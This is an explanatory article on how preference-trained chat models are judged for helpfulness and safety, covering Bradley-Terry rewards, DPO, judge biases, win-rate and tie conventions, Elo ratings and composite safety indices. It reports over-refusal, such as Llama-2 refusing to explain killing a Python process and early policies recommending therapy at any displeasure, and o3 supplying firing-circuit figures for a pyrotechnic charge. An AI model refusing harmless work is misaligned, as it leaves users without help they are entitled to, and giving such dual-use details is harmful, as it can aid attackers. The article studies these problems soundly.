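# Trade-offs between helpfulness and safety when aligned models are evaluated by several judges

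## How models are trained on preferences and then judged

Developers of chat assistants use preference training to adjust a language model towards the answers that people prefer. By this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and has usually been trained on written examples of good answers. People, or programs standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same request, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a request.

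Developers then test whether the new model is an improvement by sending the same requests to it and to an older model. They give both sets of answers to a *judge*, which here means any person or program that scores or compares answers. Developers generally want an assistant to help the user without helping anyone cause harm, and they often use different judges to measure helpfulness and safety.

### From a comparison to a reward

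*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two OpenAI models' answers to the same request. The user asked what current, battery, wire length and resistance would ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, and how likely a misfire was. o3 worked through the calculation and recommended parts (the detailed answer). GPT-5 declined to give figures, pointed to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier (the cautious answer).

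A labeller reads both and picks one, say the detailed answer. A single verdict is little use for the next request, so developers collect thousands of them and fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns one number for how much people would prefer that answer. The Bradley-Terry formula usually links the numbers to the verdicts. If the two answers have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

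$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the detailed answer has a reward of 1.5 and the cautious one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that the detailed answer wins 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is trained to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the winner's reward and $r_l$ the loser's. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the detailed answer and 1.31 if the labeller picked the cautious one, so a surprising verdict has a larger effect on the parameters.

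The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.5 does not mean that an answer is good in itself, let alone safe. Because the formula gives each answer a single number, it cannot represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also makes the same prediction whether everyone wavers, choosing the detailed answer 73% of the time, or 73% of people firmly want that answer and 27% firmly object to it.

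### From a reward to a policy

The next step adjusts the policy $\pi$ so that its answers earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. For requests $x$ and answers $y$, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

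The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

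The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the detailed and cautious answers are the only two possible and the reference model gives each half the time, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the new policy gives the detailed answer 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in favour of the detailed answer are about 22,000 to 1, although the reward model still predicts that 27% of verdicts would favour the cautious one. A weak penalty can therefore lead the policy to almost always give an answer that only a moderate majority of labellers prefer.

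Real policies have far too many possible answers for anyone to do the rescaling directly. Developers instead use reinforcement learning: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and many small updates make the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and this loop. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution round to express the reward through the policy,

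$$r(x,y)=h(y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad h(y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $h(y)$ compares the policy with the reference model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor that nobody can compute. That factor depends on the request alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply straight to the recorded comparisons:

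$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

In the example, a policy that has moved from 50:50 to 88:12 with $\beta = 0.5$ makes the bracket equal to 1, which again gives 73%. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarisation and short dialogue. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and its results depend on who made the comparisons and what question they were answering.

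### Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

Helpfulness is how well an answer serves what the user is trying to do. Yuan and colleagues graded it from 1, for an answer of no value, such as a bare refusal, to 4, for one that fully meets the request. A reply that withholds the requested details but offers a useful alternative can earn a 3. Harmlessness is how well an answer avoids causing harm or enabling someone else to cause it.

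Helpfulness and safety do not conflict for many requests. The answer to "How do I kill a Python process?" is both helpful and harmless because it only stops a computer program. A request for help from a user who says they want to blow up a building is clearly unsafe to fulfill, and OpenAI's policy calls for a polite refusal even if the information is general. The firing-circuit request falls between these cases because a fireworks crew and a bomb-maker could send the same words. Researchers call such requests *dual-use*.

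Models handle dual-use requests inconsistently. Yuan and colleagues found that o3, which answered the firing-circuit request in full, refused when the user asked for the same information using the phrase "how to light a pyrogen at a distance". *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, with the dual-use version worded five ways. On average across 20 models, all five wordings got safe answers in only 53% of the sets. In another 25%, the answer was safe or unsafe depending on the wording.

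Over-refusal is declining a request that the model could have answered without harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) give the example of Llama-2, which responded to a question about a Python process by refusing to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". They tested open models on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound risky, and found refusal rates from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B. *Blind Refusal* (2026) attributes over-refusal to safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests but also leads them to refuse harmless ones with the same surface features. It also argues that the usual definition is too narrow because it excludes refusals to help people get around unjust or absurd rules.

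The harm scale in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) puts refusals in the lowest category, so a model can look harmless simply by declining many requests. The evidence is mixed on whether models that refuse more are safer. Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their models. Airavata, which refused most often, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of OR-Bench's toxic requests. But *Blind Refusal* cites a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal across 32 frontier systems. The relationship probably depends on which models are tested and how safety is scored.

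### Kinds of judge

If an answer can be helpful without being harmless, it makes sense to judge the two qualities separately. Annotators for the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a *cost model* on the harm comparisons. Both models output a single number, but the researchers also trained the cost model on labels that mark each answer as harmful or harmless. As a result, a positive cost indicates harm and a negative cost indicates its absence, whereas zero has no such meaning on a reward scale. When people graded answers for safety, their boundary between unsafe and safe was close to a cost of zero.

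| Judge | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A request, one or two answers, and instructions | A rating, or a choice that may allow ties |
| LLM judge (a language model prompted to evaluate) | The same material, as text in a prompt | A score, a label or a choice, sometimes with reasons |
| Reward model | A request and one answer | A number, meaningful only beside the number for another answer to the same request |
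| Cost model | A request and one answer | A number, with zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful |
| Safety classifier | A request, an answer, or both | "Safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with the type and severity of harm |

A judge's instructions matter as much as its type. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes one LLM-judge prompt for giving a whole-number score from 0 to 100 based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The prompt doesn't list harm, so a high score from such a judge is not evidence of safety. OpenAI's human reviewers worked without the company's content policy, while its automated safety grader applied that policy, so their definitions of "safe" were slightly different.

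Safety classifiers also differ in what they count as unsafe. On test data from Ji and colleagues, their own classifier flagged 94% of the unsafe exchanges, Meta's Llama Guard 59% and OpenAI's Moderation API 5%. Their classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same dataset, and the others were built around different categories of harm.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

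*Pointwise* judging scores one answer at a time, while *pairwise* judging picks the better of two. Reward models, cost models and most classifiers are pointwise; people and LLM judges can do either. Yuan and colleagues used both in one study. Their reviewers rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, chose the more helpful of the two, and then gave a *balance judgement*, a single verdict on which answer better weighs helping against avoiding harm.

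A judge that has to choose between two answers can pick a winner even when they hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale, but it still picked winners in direct comparisons. On questions with almost no gap, its picks often changed when the question was repeated. Comparisons are also easier to manipulate than absolute scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features that appeal to the judge flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores.

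However, *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, found that models identified the preferred answer up to 18% more accurately when they saw both answers together. The results are compatible because a second answer gives the judge something to compare against but also gives a misleading feature more influence. Pointwise scoring also has trouble with hard cases. On a scale from 0 to 3, the automated harm grader that Uppaal and colleagues used differed from the average human score by 0.17 points on benign prompts and by 0.78 on dual-use ones.

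Pairwise judging is also prone to *position bias*, meaning that the verdict depends on which answer comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed four LLM judges 1,200 pairs of news summaries in both orders. Between 24% and 53% of forced choices flipped with the order, depending on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency from 25% to 76% for three other models. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for one pair.

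*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of preferring A becomes $\sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(r_A - r_B - b)$ when it comes second, where $b$ is the judge's bias toward the first position. With the earlier gap of 1 and a judge that favors the second position ($b=-1.5$), the better answer wins 38% of the time when shown first and 92% when shown second. Averaging the two orders gives 65%, so the better answer wins overall, but less often than the 73% expected from an unbiased judge.

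Evaluators therefore either randomise the order or ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Randomising spreads the advantage evenly over the two models but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Allowing the verdict "equal" also helps. In experiments by Zarei and colleagues, combining this option with a step in which the judge reflects on separate criteria cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. They also found a bias towards longer summaries, which swapping the order cannot remove. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and 57% once the summaries had similar lengths.

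### Different verdicts on the same answers

Correcting for order does not make judges agree. Cai and colleagues, who had 21 LLM judges make more than 410,000 comparisons in both orders, treat the remaining gap between LLM and human preferences as a separate problem that needs human labels to fix. Judges can differ even over whether an answer is harmful. Hasan and Biswas gave the same Llama-3.1-8B answers to two LLM judges. The judges found similar rates of refusal for harmless requests (8.61% and 8.71%), but their rates of unsafe answers to toxic requests differed tenfold (0.11% and 1.12%). They disagreed mostly over answers with partial disclaimers or indirect assistance.

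If a new model writes answers like o3's to the firing-circuit request and an old model writes answers like GPT-5's, a judge of usefulness may well prefer the new model while a judge of safety prefers the old one. The new model would then have a high preference win rate but a low safety win rate, even though both judges compared the same answers. It is unclear what a developer should conclude from this disagreement when swapping the order of the answers reveals no mistake by either judge.

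## Preference, safety and combined win rates

For each request, one judge compares the new model's answer with the old model's on preference, and another compares them on safety. Developers usually start by summarising these verdicts as three win rates, for preference, safety and the two combined. These rates overlap more than they appear to in a table of results.

### Definitions

Call the models A and B, and number the comparisons from 1 to $n$. Let $X_i$ be A's credit for preference in comparison $i$: 1 if the judge prefers A's answer, 0 if the judge prefers B's, and ½ for a tie. Let $Y_i$ be A's credit for safety on the same scale. Then

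$$p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_i,\qquad s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_i,\qquad c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_iY_i .$$

The *preference win rate* is $p$, the *safety win rate* is $s$ and the *combined win rate* is $c$. Without ties, $X_iY_i$ equals 1 only when A's answer is both preferred and safer, so $c$ is the share of comparisons that A wins on both counts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) reports all three, using an LLM judge for preference and a cost model for safety.

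Evaluators who use a reward model as the preference judge have to decide what to record. For the earlier rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, an evaluator can enter a win ($X_i=1$) or the Bradley-Terry probability itself ($X_i=0.73$). If every comparison looked like this one, entering wins would give a preference win rate of 100% and entering probabilities would give 73%. Researchers who study training as a game between two policies use probabilities and average over the answers that both models might give:

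$$V(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\mathbb{E}_{y_A\sim\pi_A,\;y_B\sim\pi_B}\big[P(y_A\succ y_B)\big].$$

Under either convention, the two models' preference win rates add up to 100%, and so do their safety win rates, but their combined win rates usually do not.

A safety win also depends on the evaluator's question. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), an LLM judge decides separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmless, where harmlessness means having "less harmful content". The harmlessness prompt in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) adds that a harmless response should "prioritize empathy and respect" and avoid inflammatory language. Under that wording, a curt refusal could plausibly lose to a warm answer that discloses more than it should. The same safety win rate may therefore measure different things under the two prompts.

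### What the combined rate adds

In the firing-circuit example the two verdicts go to different models, so neither earns a combined win. If there are no ties, every comparison falls into one of four cells:

| | A's answer is safer | B's answer is safer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A's answer | $c$ | $p-c$ | $p$ |
| Judge prefers B's answer | $s-c$ | $1-p-s+c$ | $1-p$ |
| Total | $s$ | $1-s$ | 1 |

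No cell can be negative. The cell where B wins twice therefore requires $c\ge p+s-1$, and the two split cells require $c\le p$ and $c\le s$. Together,

$$\max(0,\;p+s-1)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\min(p,\,s).$$

If A wins 55% of comparisons on preference and 60% on safety, its combined win rate can be anything from 15% to 55%. If the two verdicts are statistically independent, it is 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%.

| Relation between the verdicts | A wins both | A wins preference only | A wins safety only | B wins both | A's lead |
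|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As opposed as possible | 15% | 40% | 45% | 0% | 15 points |
| Independent | 33% | 22% | 27% | 18% | 15 points |
| As aligned as possible | 55% | 0% | 5% | 40% | 15 points |

A's lead over B in combined win rate is the same in every row. B's combined win rate is $1-p-s+c$, so A's lead is $c-(1-p-s+c)=p+s-1$, which depends only on the preference and safety win rates. The only additional information in the combined rate is how often A wins on both preference and safety for the same request. The difference $c-ps$ is the covariance of the two verdicts, so it is positive when A's wins coincide more often than they would if the verdicts were independent.

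A combined win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rival's. In the table, the models with combined rates of 55% and 15% both lead their rivals by 15 points, because the rivals' rates are 40% and 0%. Two models that split each verdict evenly can each have any combined rate from 0% to 50%, and both have 25% if the verdicts are independent, so a new model with a combined rate of 30% may well be ahead. Very high rates are easier to interpret because $c$ cannot exceed $p$ or $s$. A combined rate of 80% means that both are at least 80%.

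The overlap between wins also affects how precisely a test measures the lead. In a single comparison, A's net result is 1 if it wins both verdicts, −1 if it loses both and 0 if they split. The variance of that result is $c+c'-(p+s-1)^2$, where $c'$ is B's combined win rate. With 500 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point lead is about 3 points in the most opposed case, 6 points under independence and 8 points in the most aligned case. A test with many split verdicts therefore measures the lead more precisely, but makes it harder to say which model a developer should choose.

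An average over mixed requests can also hide how preference and safety are related. For example, two equally matched models, A and B, might be tested on equal numbers of everyday and dual-use requests. If the preferred answer to an everyday request is always the safer one, A wins on both measures for 50% of those requests. If the preferred answer to a dual-use request is always the less safe one, A never wins on both there. A's combined win rate is then 25% overall, as it would be if the verdicts were independent, even though one verdict fully determines the other within each type of request. Yuan and colleagues report safety and helpfulness separately for benign, dual-use and malicious requests, and a similar breakdown would reveal this pattern. But it depends on sorting the requests well, and they acknowledge that their classifier labels some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

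### Ties

If model A wins 40 of 100 comparisons with model B, ties 35 and loses 25, its win rate is 40% counting only outright wins, 57.5% counting each tie as half a win, and 61.5% leaving out ties. Counting ties as half a win makes the two models' win rates add up to 100%. Counting only outright wins makes A look like the loser to readers who expect 50% to mean parity, and leaving out ties makes a small difference look larger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reports the shares of wins, ties and losses separately for overall quality, helpfulness and harmlessness, so readers can apply any of these conventions.

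Some judges cannot return a tie. The two questions in *Probing Preference Representations* allow only "A" or "B", even if neither response contains anything harmful. The judge in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* must also choose, and its prompt forbids it from replying that it can't assist. When two responses are nearly equal, forcing a choice means that position bias and other noise decide some of the wins.

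The way ties are counted affects safety win rates more than preference win rates, because both answers to an ordinary request are normally harmless. In 100 comparisons, for example, both answers might be safe 88 times, only model A's 8 times, only model B's twice, and neither twice. A yes/no safety classifier that makes no mistakes would return 90 ties. A's safety win rate would then be 8% if only outright wins count, 53% if each tie counts as half a win, and 80% if ties are excluded.

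A cost model gives each answer a number with many decimal places, so it almost never produces a tie. If one harmless answer has a cost of −6.2 and the other −5.9, the first counts as safer. Suppose A's answer has the lower cost in 60 of the 88 pairs where both answers are harmless and in one of the two pairs where both are unsafe. Adding the 8 pairs in which only A is safe brings its safety win rate to 69%. Yet only 10 comparisons have one harmful answer and one harmless answer. The cost differences among harmless answers might reflect a wider margin of safety, but they might equally reflect a blander tone or a shorter answer.

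An evaluator can reduce this effect by declaring a tie whenever both costs are below zero, because Ji and colleagues' cost model learned zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Pairs with at least one harmful answer keep their winner, including pairs of harmful answers that differ in severity. The evaluator could instead require a minimum gap between the costs, but would then have to choose its size.

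Ties also complicate the combined rate. If the judge prefers A's answer and both answers are harmless, a strict count gives A no combined win, which would hold a model below 8% in the classifier example however helpful it was. The product $X_iY_i$ gives half a win instead. It has another advantage, because for any credits

$$XY-(1-X)(1-Y)=X+Y-1,$$

and A's lead remains $p+s-1$ even with ties. Under the strict count that relation fails. A strict combined rate from a classifier and one from a cost model are therefore not comparable, even for the same answers.

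### Cross-play

With more than two models, developers can run *cross-play*, which compares every pair of models on the same requests. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 500 requests require 22,500 comparisons, or 45,000 calls to an LLM judge if it compares each pair of answers in both orders. A cost model needs only 5,000 scores because it scores each answer separately, and the evaluator can reuse that score against all nine opponents.

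Each cell in the results grid gives the row model's win rate against the column model. Averaging a row gives one figure per model, but that figure depends on which other models are in the grid. Suppose B beats A 55% of the time and the other three models are weak, with A beating each of them 95% of the time and B beating each 85% of the time. A then averages 82.5% and B averages 77.5%, so A ranks first even though it loses to B more often than it wins. Weak opponents are common in practice. For example, Horwitz and colleagues include copies of their own starting model with randomness turned up until the output is nearly degenerate.

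### Elo-type ratings

Ratings of the kind that Arpad Elo devised for chess reduce the grid to one number per model while allowing for the strength of each opponent. If the models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

$$P_{AB}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}} .$$

If model A is rated 100 Elo points above model B, A should win 64% of the time, and a gap of 400 points raises that to 91%. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units and rates a whole model instead of a single answer. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

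Chess organisers update ratings after each game. A player's rating rises by $K(X-P)$, where $X$ is the result, $P$ is the predicted chance and $K$ sets the size of the step. That suits players who improve or decline, but it makes the final rating depend on the order of the games. A finished language model stays the same throughout a test, so evaluators can fit all the ratings at once by choosing those that make the observed results most probable:

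$$\max_{R}\;\sum_{i<j}\big[w_{ij}\log P_{ij}+w_{ji}\log P_{ji}\big],$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of wins for model $i$ over model $j$, with half a win for each tie. At the best fit, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the evaluator fixes one model at a round number such as 1,000. A model that wins every comparison would get an infinite rating unless the evaluator adds a small penalty on extreme values.

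Ratings can hide differences between pairwise win rates. In one example with 100 comparisons per pair, A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A and C win 50 each. The best-fitting ratings put A about 23 points above B and C about 23 points below B. The predicted win rates are then 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C. The prediction for A against C is seven percentage points too high, and the other two are seven too low. Publishing the grid of pairwise win rates next to the ratings lets readers see such a misfit.

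Combined win rates do not fit this formula directly because a split verdict has no winner. If the evaluator drops split verdicts, A's score against B in the earlier three-row table becomes 100% in the most opposed case, 65% under independence and 58% in the most aligned case. If each split verdict counts as half a win, A's score is

$$c+\tfrac12(1-c-c')=\tfrac12(p+s),$$

which is 57.5% in all three. A "combined" rating with half credit is then only an equal average of preference and safety. Fitting one rating for preference and another for safety keeps more information.

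A safety rating also depends on which models are compared. The safest model in an unsafe group will have the top rating, and its rating can fall when a safer model is added, even though its answers have not changed. The safety grades in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* have a similar limit because they compare a system with a reference group of accessible models. A good grade indicates that a system's risk is no higher than the group's, "not that it is risk free". MLCommons lists three sources of uncertainty that also apply to win rates: the choice of prompts, errors by the evaluator models, and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt.

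### Other ways to combine two measures

Win rates ignore the size of a difference. An answer that is slightly more useful and much more dangerous gets one win for helpfulness and one loss for safety, the same as an answer that is much more useful and slightly more dangerous. A single judgement of the overall balance can take size into account. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), an LLM judge must choose the better response overall, "no matter how close it is". The criterion in the prompt is as much help as possible without unethical or harmful assistance. Under the overall prompt in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the judge must rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and then prioritise harmlessness.

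Neither prompt specifies how much harm is acceptable for a given gain in helpfulness. The judge decides case by case, and changing one sentence of the instructions may change how it weighs the two. A developer who sees only that a model won 58% of balance judgements cannot tell whether it became more helpful, safer or merely better suited to the judge's priorities.

Yuan and colleagues mark each answer as safe or unsafe and average helpfulness over the safe answers only, so that a dangerous answer cannot raise the score by being useful. However, each model's average then covers a different set of requests. For example, if two models both earn the top grade of 4 on 80 easy requests, they may still differ on 20 hard ones, where the first gives safe partial answers graded 2 and the second gives full but unsafe answers. The first model averages 3.6, while the second averages 4.0 because its 20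 unsafe answers are excluded. The average is therefore informative only alongside the share of safe answers, which Yuan and colleagues also report.

A weighted mean makes the relative importance of safety and helpfulness explicit. It equals $wa+(1-w)b$, where $a$ is the safety score, $b$ the helpfulness score and $w$ the weight on safety. A *harmonic mean*, $2ab/(a+b)$, penalizes imbalance more. Scores of 95 and 40 have an ordinary mean of 67.5 and a harmonic mean of 56.3. HiveTrace, which rates filters that screen a chat model's incoming requests and its answers, takes the harmonic mean of the share of safe content a filter lets through and the share of harmful content it catches, so a filter that blocks everything scores zero.

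A safety threshold avoids trading safety for helpfulness. The evaluator discards every model whose share of safe answers falls below a set level and ranks the others by helpfulness, so a model below the threshold cannot make up for it by being more helpful. The drawback is that one or two answers can remove a model near the threshold from the ranking. A model whose true share is exactly at the threshold will fall below it in roughly half of all tests.

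Three hypothetical models illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. Ash is cautious, Cedar answers almost everything, and Birch is in between. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 100 on safe answers only.

| Measure | Ash | Birch | Cedar | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe answers | 99 | 94 | 78 | Ash |
| Helpfulness over safe answers | 60 | 75 | 88 | Cedar |
| Mean, equal weights | 79.5 | 84.5 | 83.0 | Birch |
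| Mean, 80% of the weight on safety | 91.2 | 90.2 | 80.0 | Ash |
| Harmonic mean | 74.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 | Birch |
| Helpfulness, with at least 90% safe | 60 | 75 | excluded | Birch |
| Helpfulness, with at least 95% safe | 60 | excluded | excluded | Ash |

With a weighted mean, Cedar leads when safety has less than about 45% of the weight. Birch leads from there to 75%, and Ash leads above that. A developer who chooses the weight after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner. A balance judgement has no row because it depends on how the models' answers compare on each request, which these two scores do not measure.

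### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a composite score of this type on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis is an independent tester of AI models, and its Safety Index combines five evaluations. Four of them are public: OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model still refuses when the user applies common tricks for getting around refusals. The launch charts draw on 56 models. (The similarly named Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has experts grade companies, from A to F, and does not score individual models.)

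The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers. Artificial Analysis says it includes the harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. Refusals of harmful requests carry more weight because of how serious the covered harms are. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, is a plain average of six tests of high-risk behaviour.

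The weight and the type of mean determine how well a refusal-weighted mean discourages blanket refusal. For example, with 70% of the weight on refusals, an arithmetic mean would give 70 to a model that refuses everything and 69.5 to one that refuses 65% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean would give zero to the model that refuses everything. Publishing the refusal and answer rates alongside the composite score lets a buyer spot a high score that comes mostly from refusing.

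Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. It does this to imitate what a motivated attacker could do with each, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. However, a gap between a proprietary model and an open one may come from the filters around the proprietary model. The index is therefore better evidence about what a user can get from a system than about how well the developer trained the underlying model.

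Adding evaluations to a composite does not necessarily add information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The method infers hidden traits from the pattern of results on individual test items. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover a model's score. If several parts of a composite mostly measure strictness in refusing, that trait gets more weight than the published formula suggests. The Safety Index seems open to this problem, since it scores models on what they refuse and what they answer.

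Artificial Analysis deliberately kept the composite narrow. The harmful requests cover areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis leaves bias, manipulation and ideological preference for later because the right response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. An earlier composite, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), tested 24 models on five benchmarks and included discrimination, harassment and deception among its six categories of risk.

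The Safety Index also focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Refusing those requests is clearly right, so refusal is a reasonable proxy for safety. It is a worse proxy for dual-use requests such as the firing-circuit one, where GPT-5 neither fully refused nor fully complied.

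## Why the preferred answer is not always the safer one

A model can win on preference and lose on safety for several reasons. Developers often say that it has traded safety for helpfulness, and it may have, because the most useful answer to some requests is also harmful, and every model has to give up some of one or the other. The same pair of win rates can also come from a test with an unusual mix of harmless and harmful requests, or from a preference judge whose instructions left safety out. Judges also make mistakes and apply different standards, which can be enough to make their verdicts differ. A developer who knows the cause can decide whether to retrain the model, reweight the test or rewrite the judge's prompt.

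### Requests whose most useful answer is harmful

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both helpfulness and safety and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates. A developer whose model is on the frontier cannot improve one quality without reducing the other.

Ash, Birch and Cedar, the three hypothetical models compared earlier, all lie on the frontier of their small group, because the safer models among them are less helpful. A fourth model with 90% safe answers and a helpfulness of 70 would lie inside the frontier, since Birch is better on both measures, with 94% and 75. The fourth model's developer could improve both figures at once and does not yet face a trade-off. Birch's developer could match Cedar's helpfulness only by giving up 16 points of safe answers, until somebody trains a model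 that beats both Birch and Cedar.

Individual requests have frontiers too. For "How do I kill a Python process?" the plain answer is both the most helpful and the safest, so the frontier is a single point. For the firing-circuit request, o3's figures are more useful, but GPT-5's offer of a checklist is safer. If that offer is as safe as a bare refusal, the refusal is off the frontier because it helps the user less.

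The firing-circuit request creates a conflict because the model cannot see who is asking. Let $q$ be the share of senders who intend harm, $b$ the extra benefit of the detailed answer to an honest sender, and $d$ the damage it does in the wrong hands. Giving that answer does more good than harm on average only if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{b}{b+d}.$$

If answering a malicious sender does 99 times as much harm as answering an honest one does good, the developer should withhold the figures once more than 1% of senders are malicious, even though nearly all the people who then get the less useful answer are honest. Two careful judges can easily disagree about this case if one imagines the sender as a fireworks crew and the other as a bomb-maker.

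Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some workers asked a model for help with everyday tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on one set scored well below the 50% expected by chance on the other, which means it usually preferred the wrong answer. On requests written to provoke harm, the answer that looked more helpful was usually the more harmful one.

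Training on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together largely resolved the conflict between them. The mixed reward models learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusal in harmful ones. Larger models did better on both and depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data. Crowdworkers found policies trained for helpfulness alone far easier to provoke into harmful replies, while policies trained for both were still very helpful and much less harmful. Much of the conflict therefore came from reward models that had seen only one kind of request and so had not learned to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones.

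Earlier in the project, many of Bai and colleagues' policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers attribute this to how easy refusing is to learn. A policy can score very well on harmful requests by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes a different skill for each task. When they plotted the scores, they found that they had trained too far on harmlessness, where the policy was already at the upper edge of anything in the training data, and not far enough on helpfulness, where it was not.

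The way Bai and colleagues collected their data contributed to this. Because workers always picked the more harmful answer, the conversations contained few examples of a very good response to a harmful request, such as explaining the danger and trying to talk the user out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". OpenAI's later safe-completion training also rewards answers between compliance and refusal.

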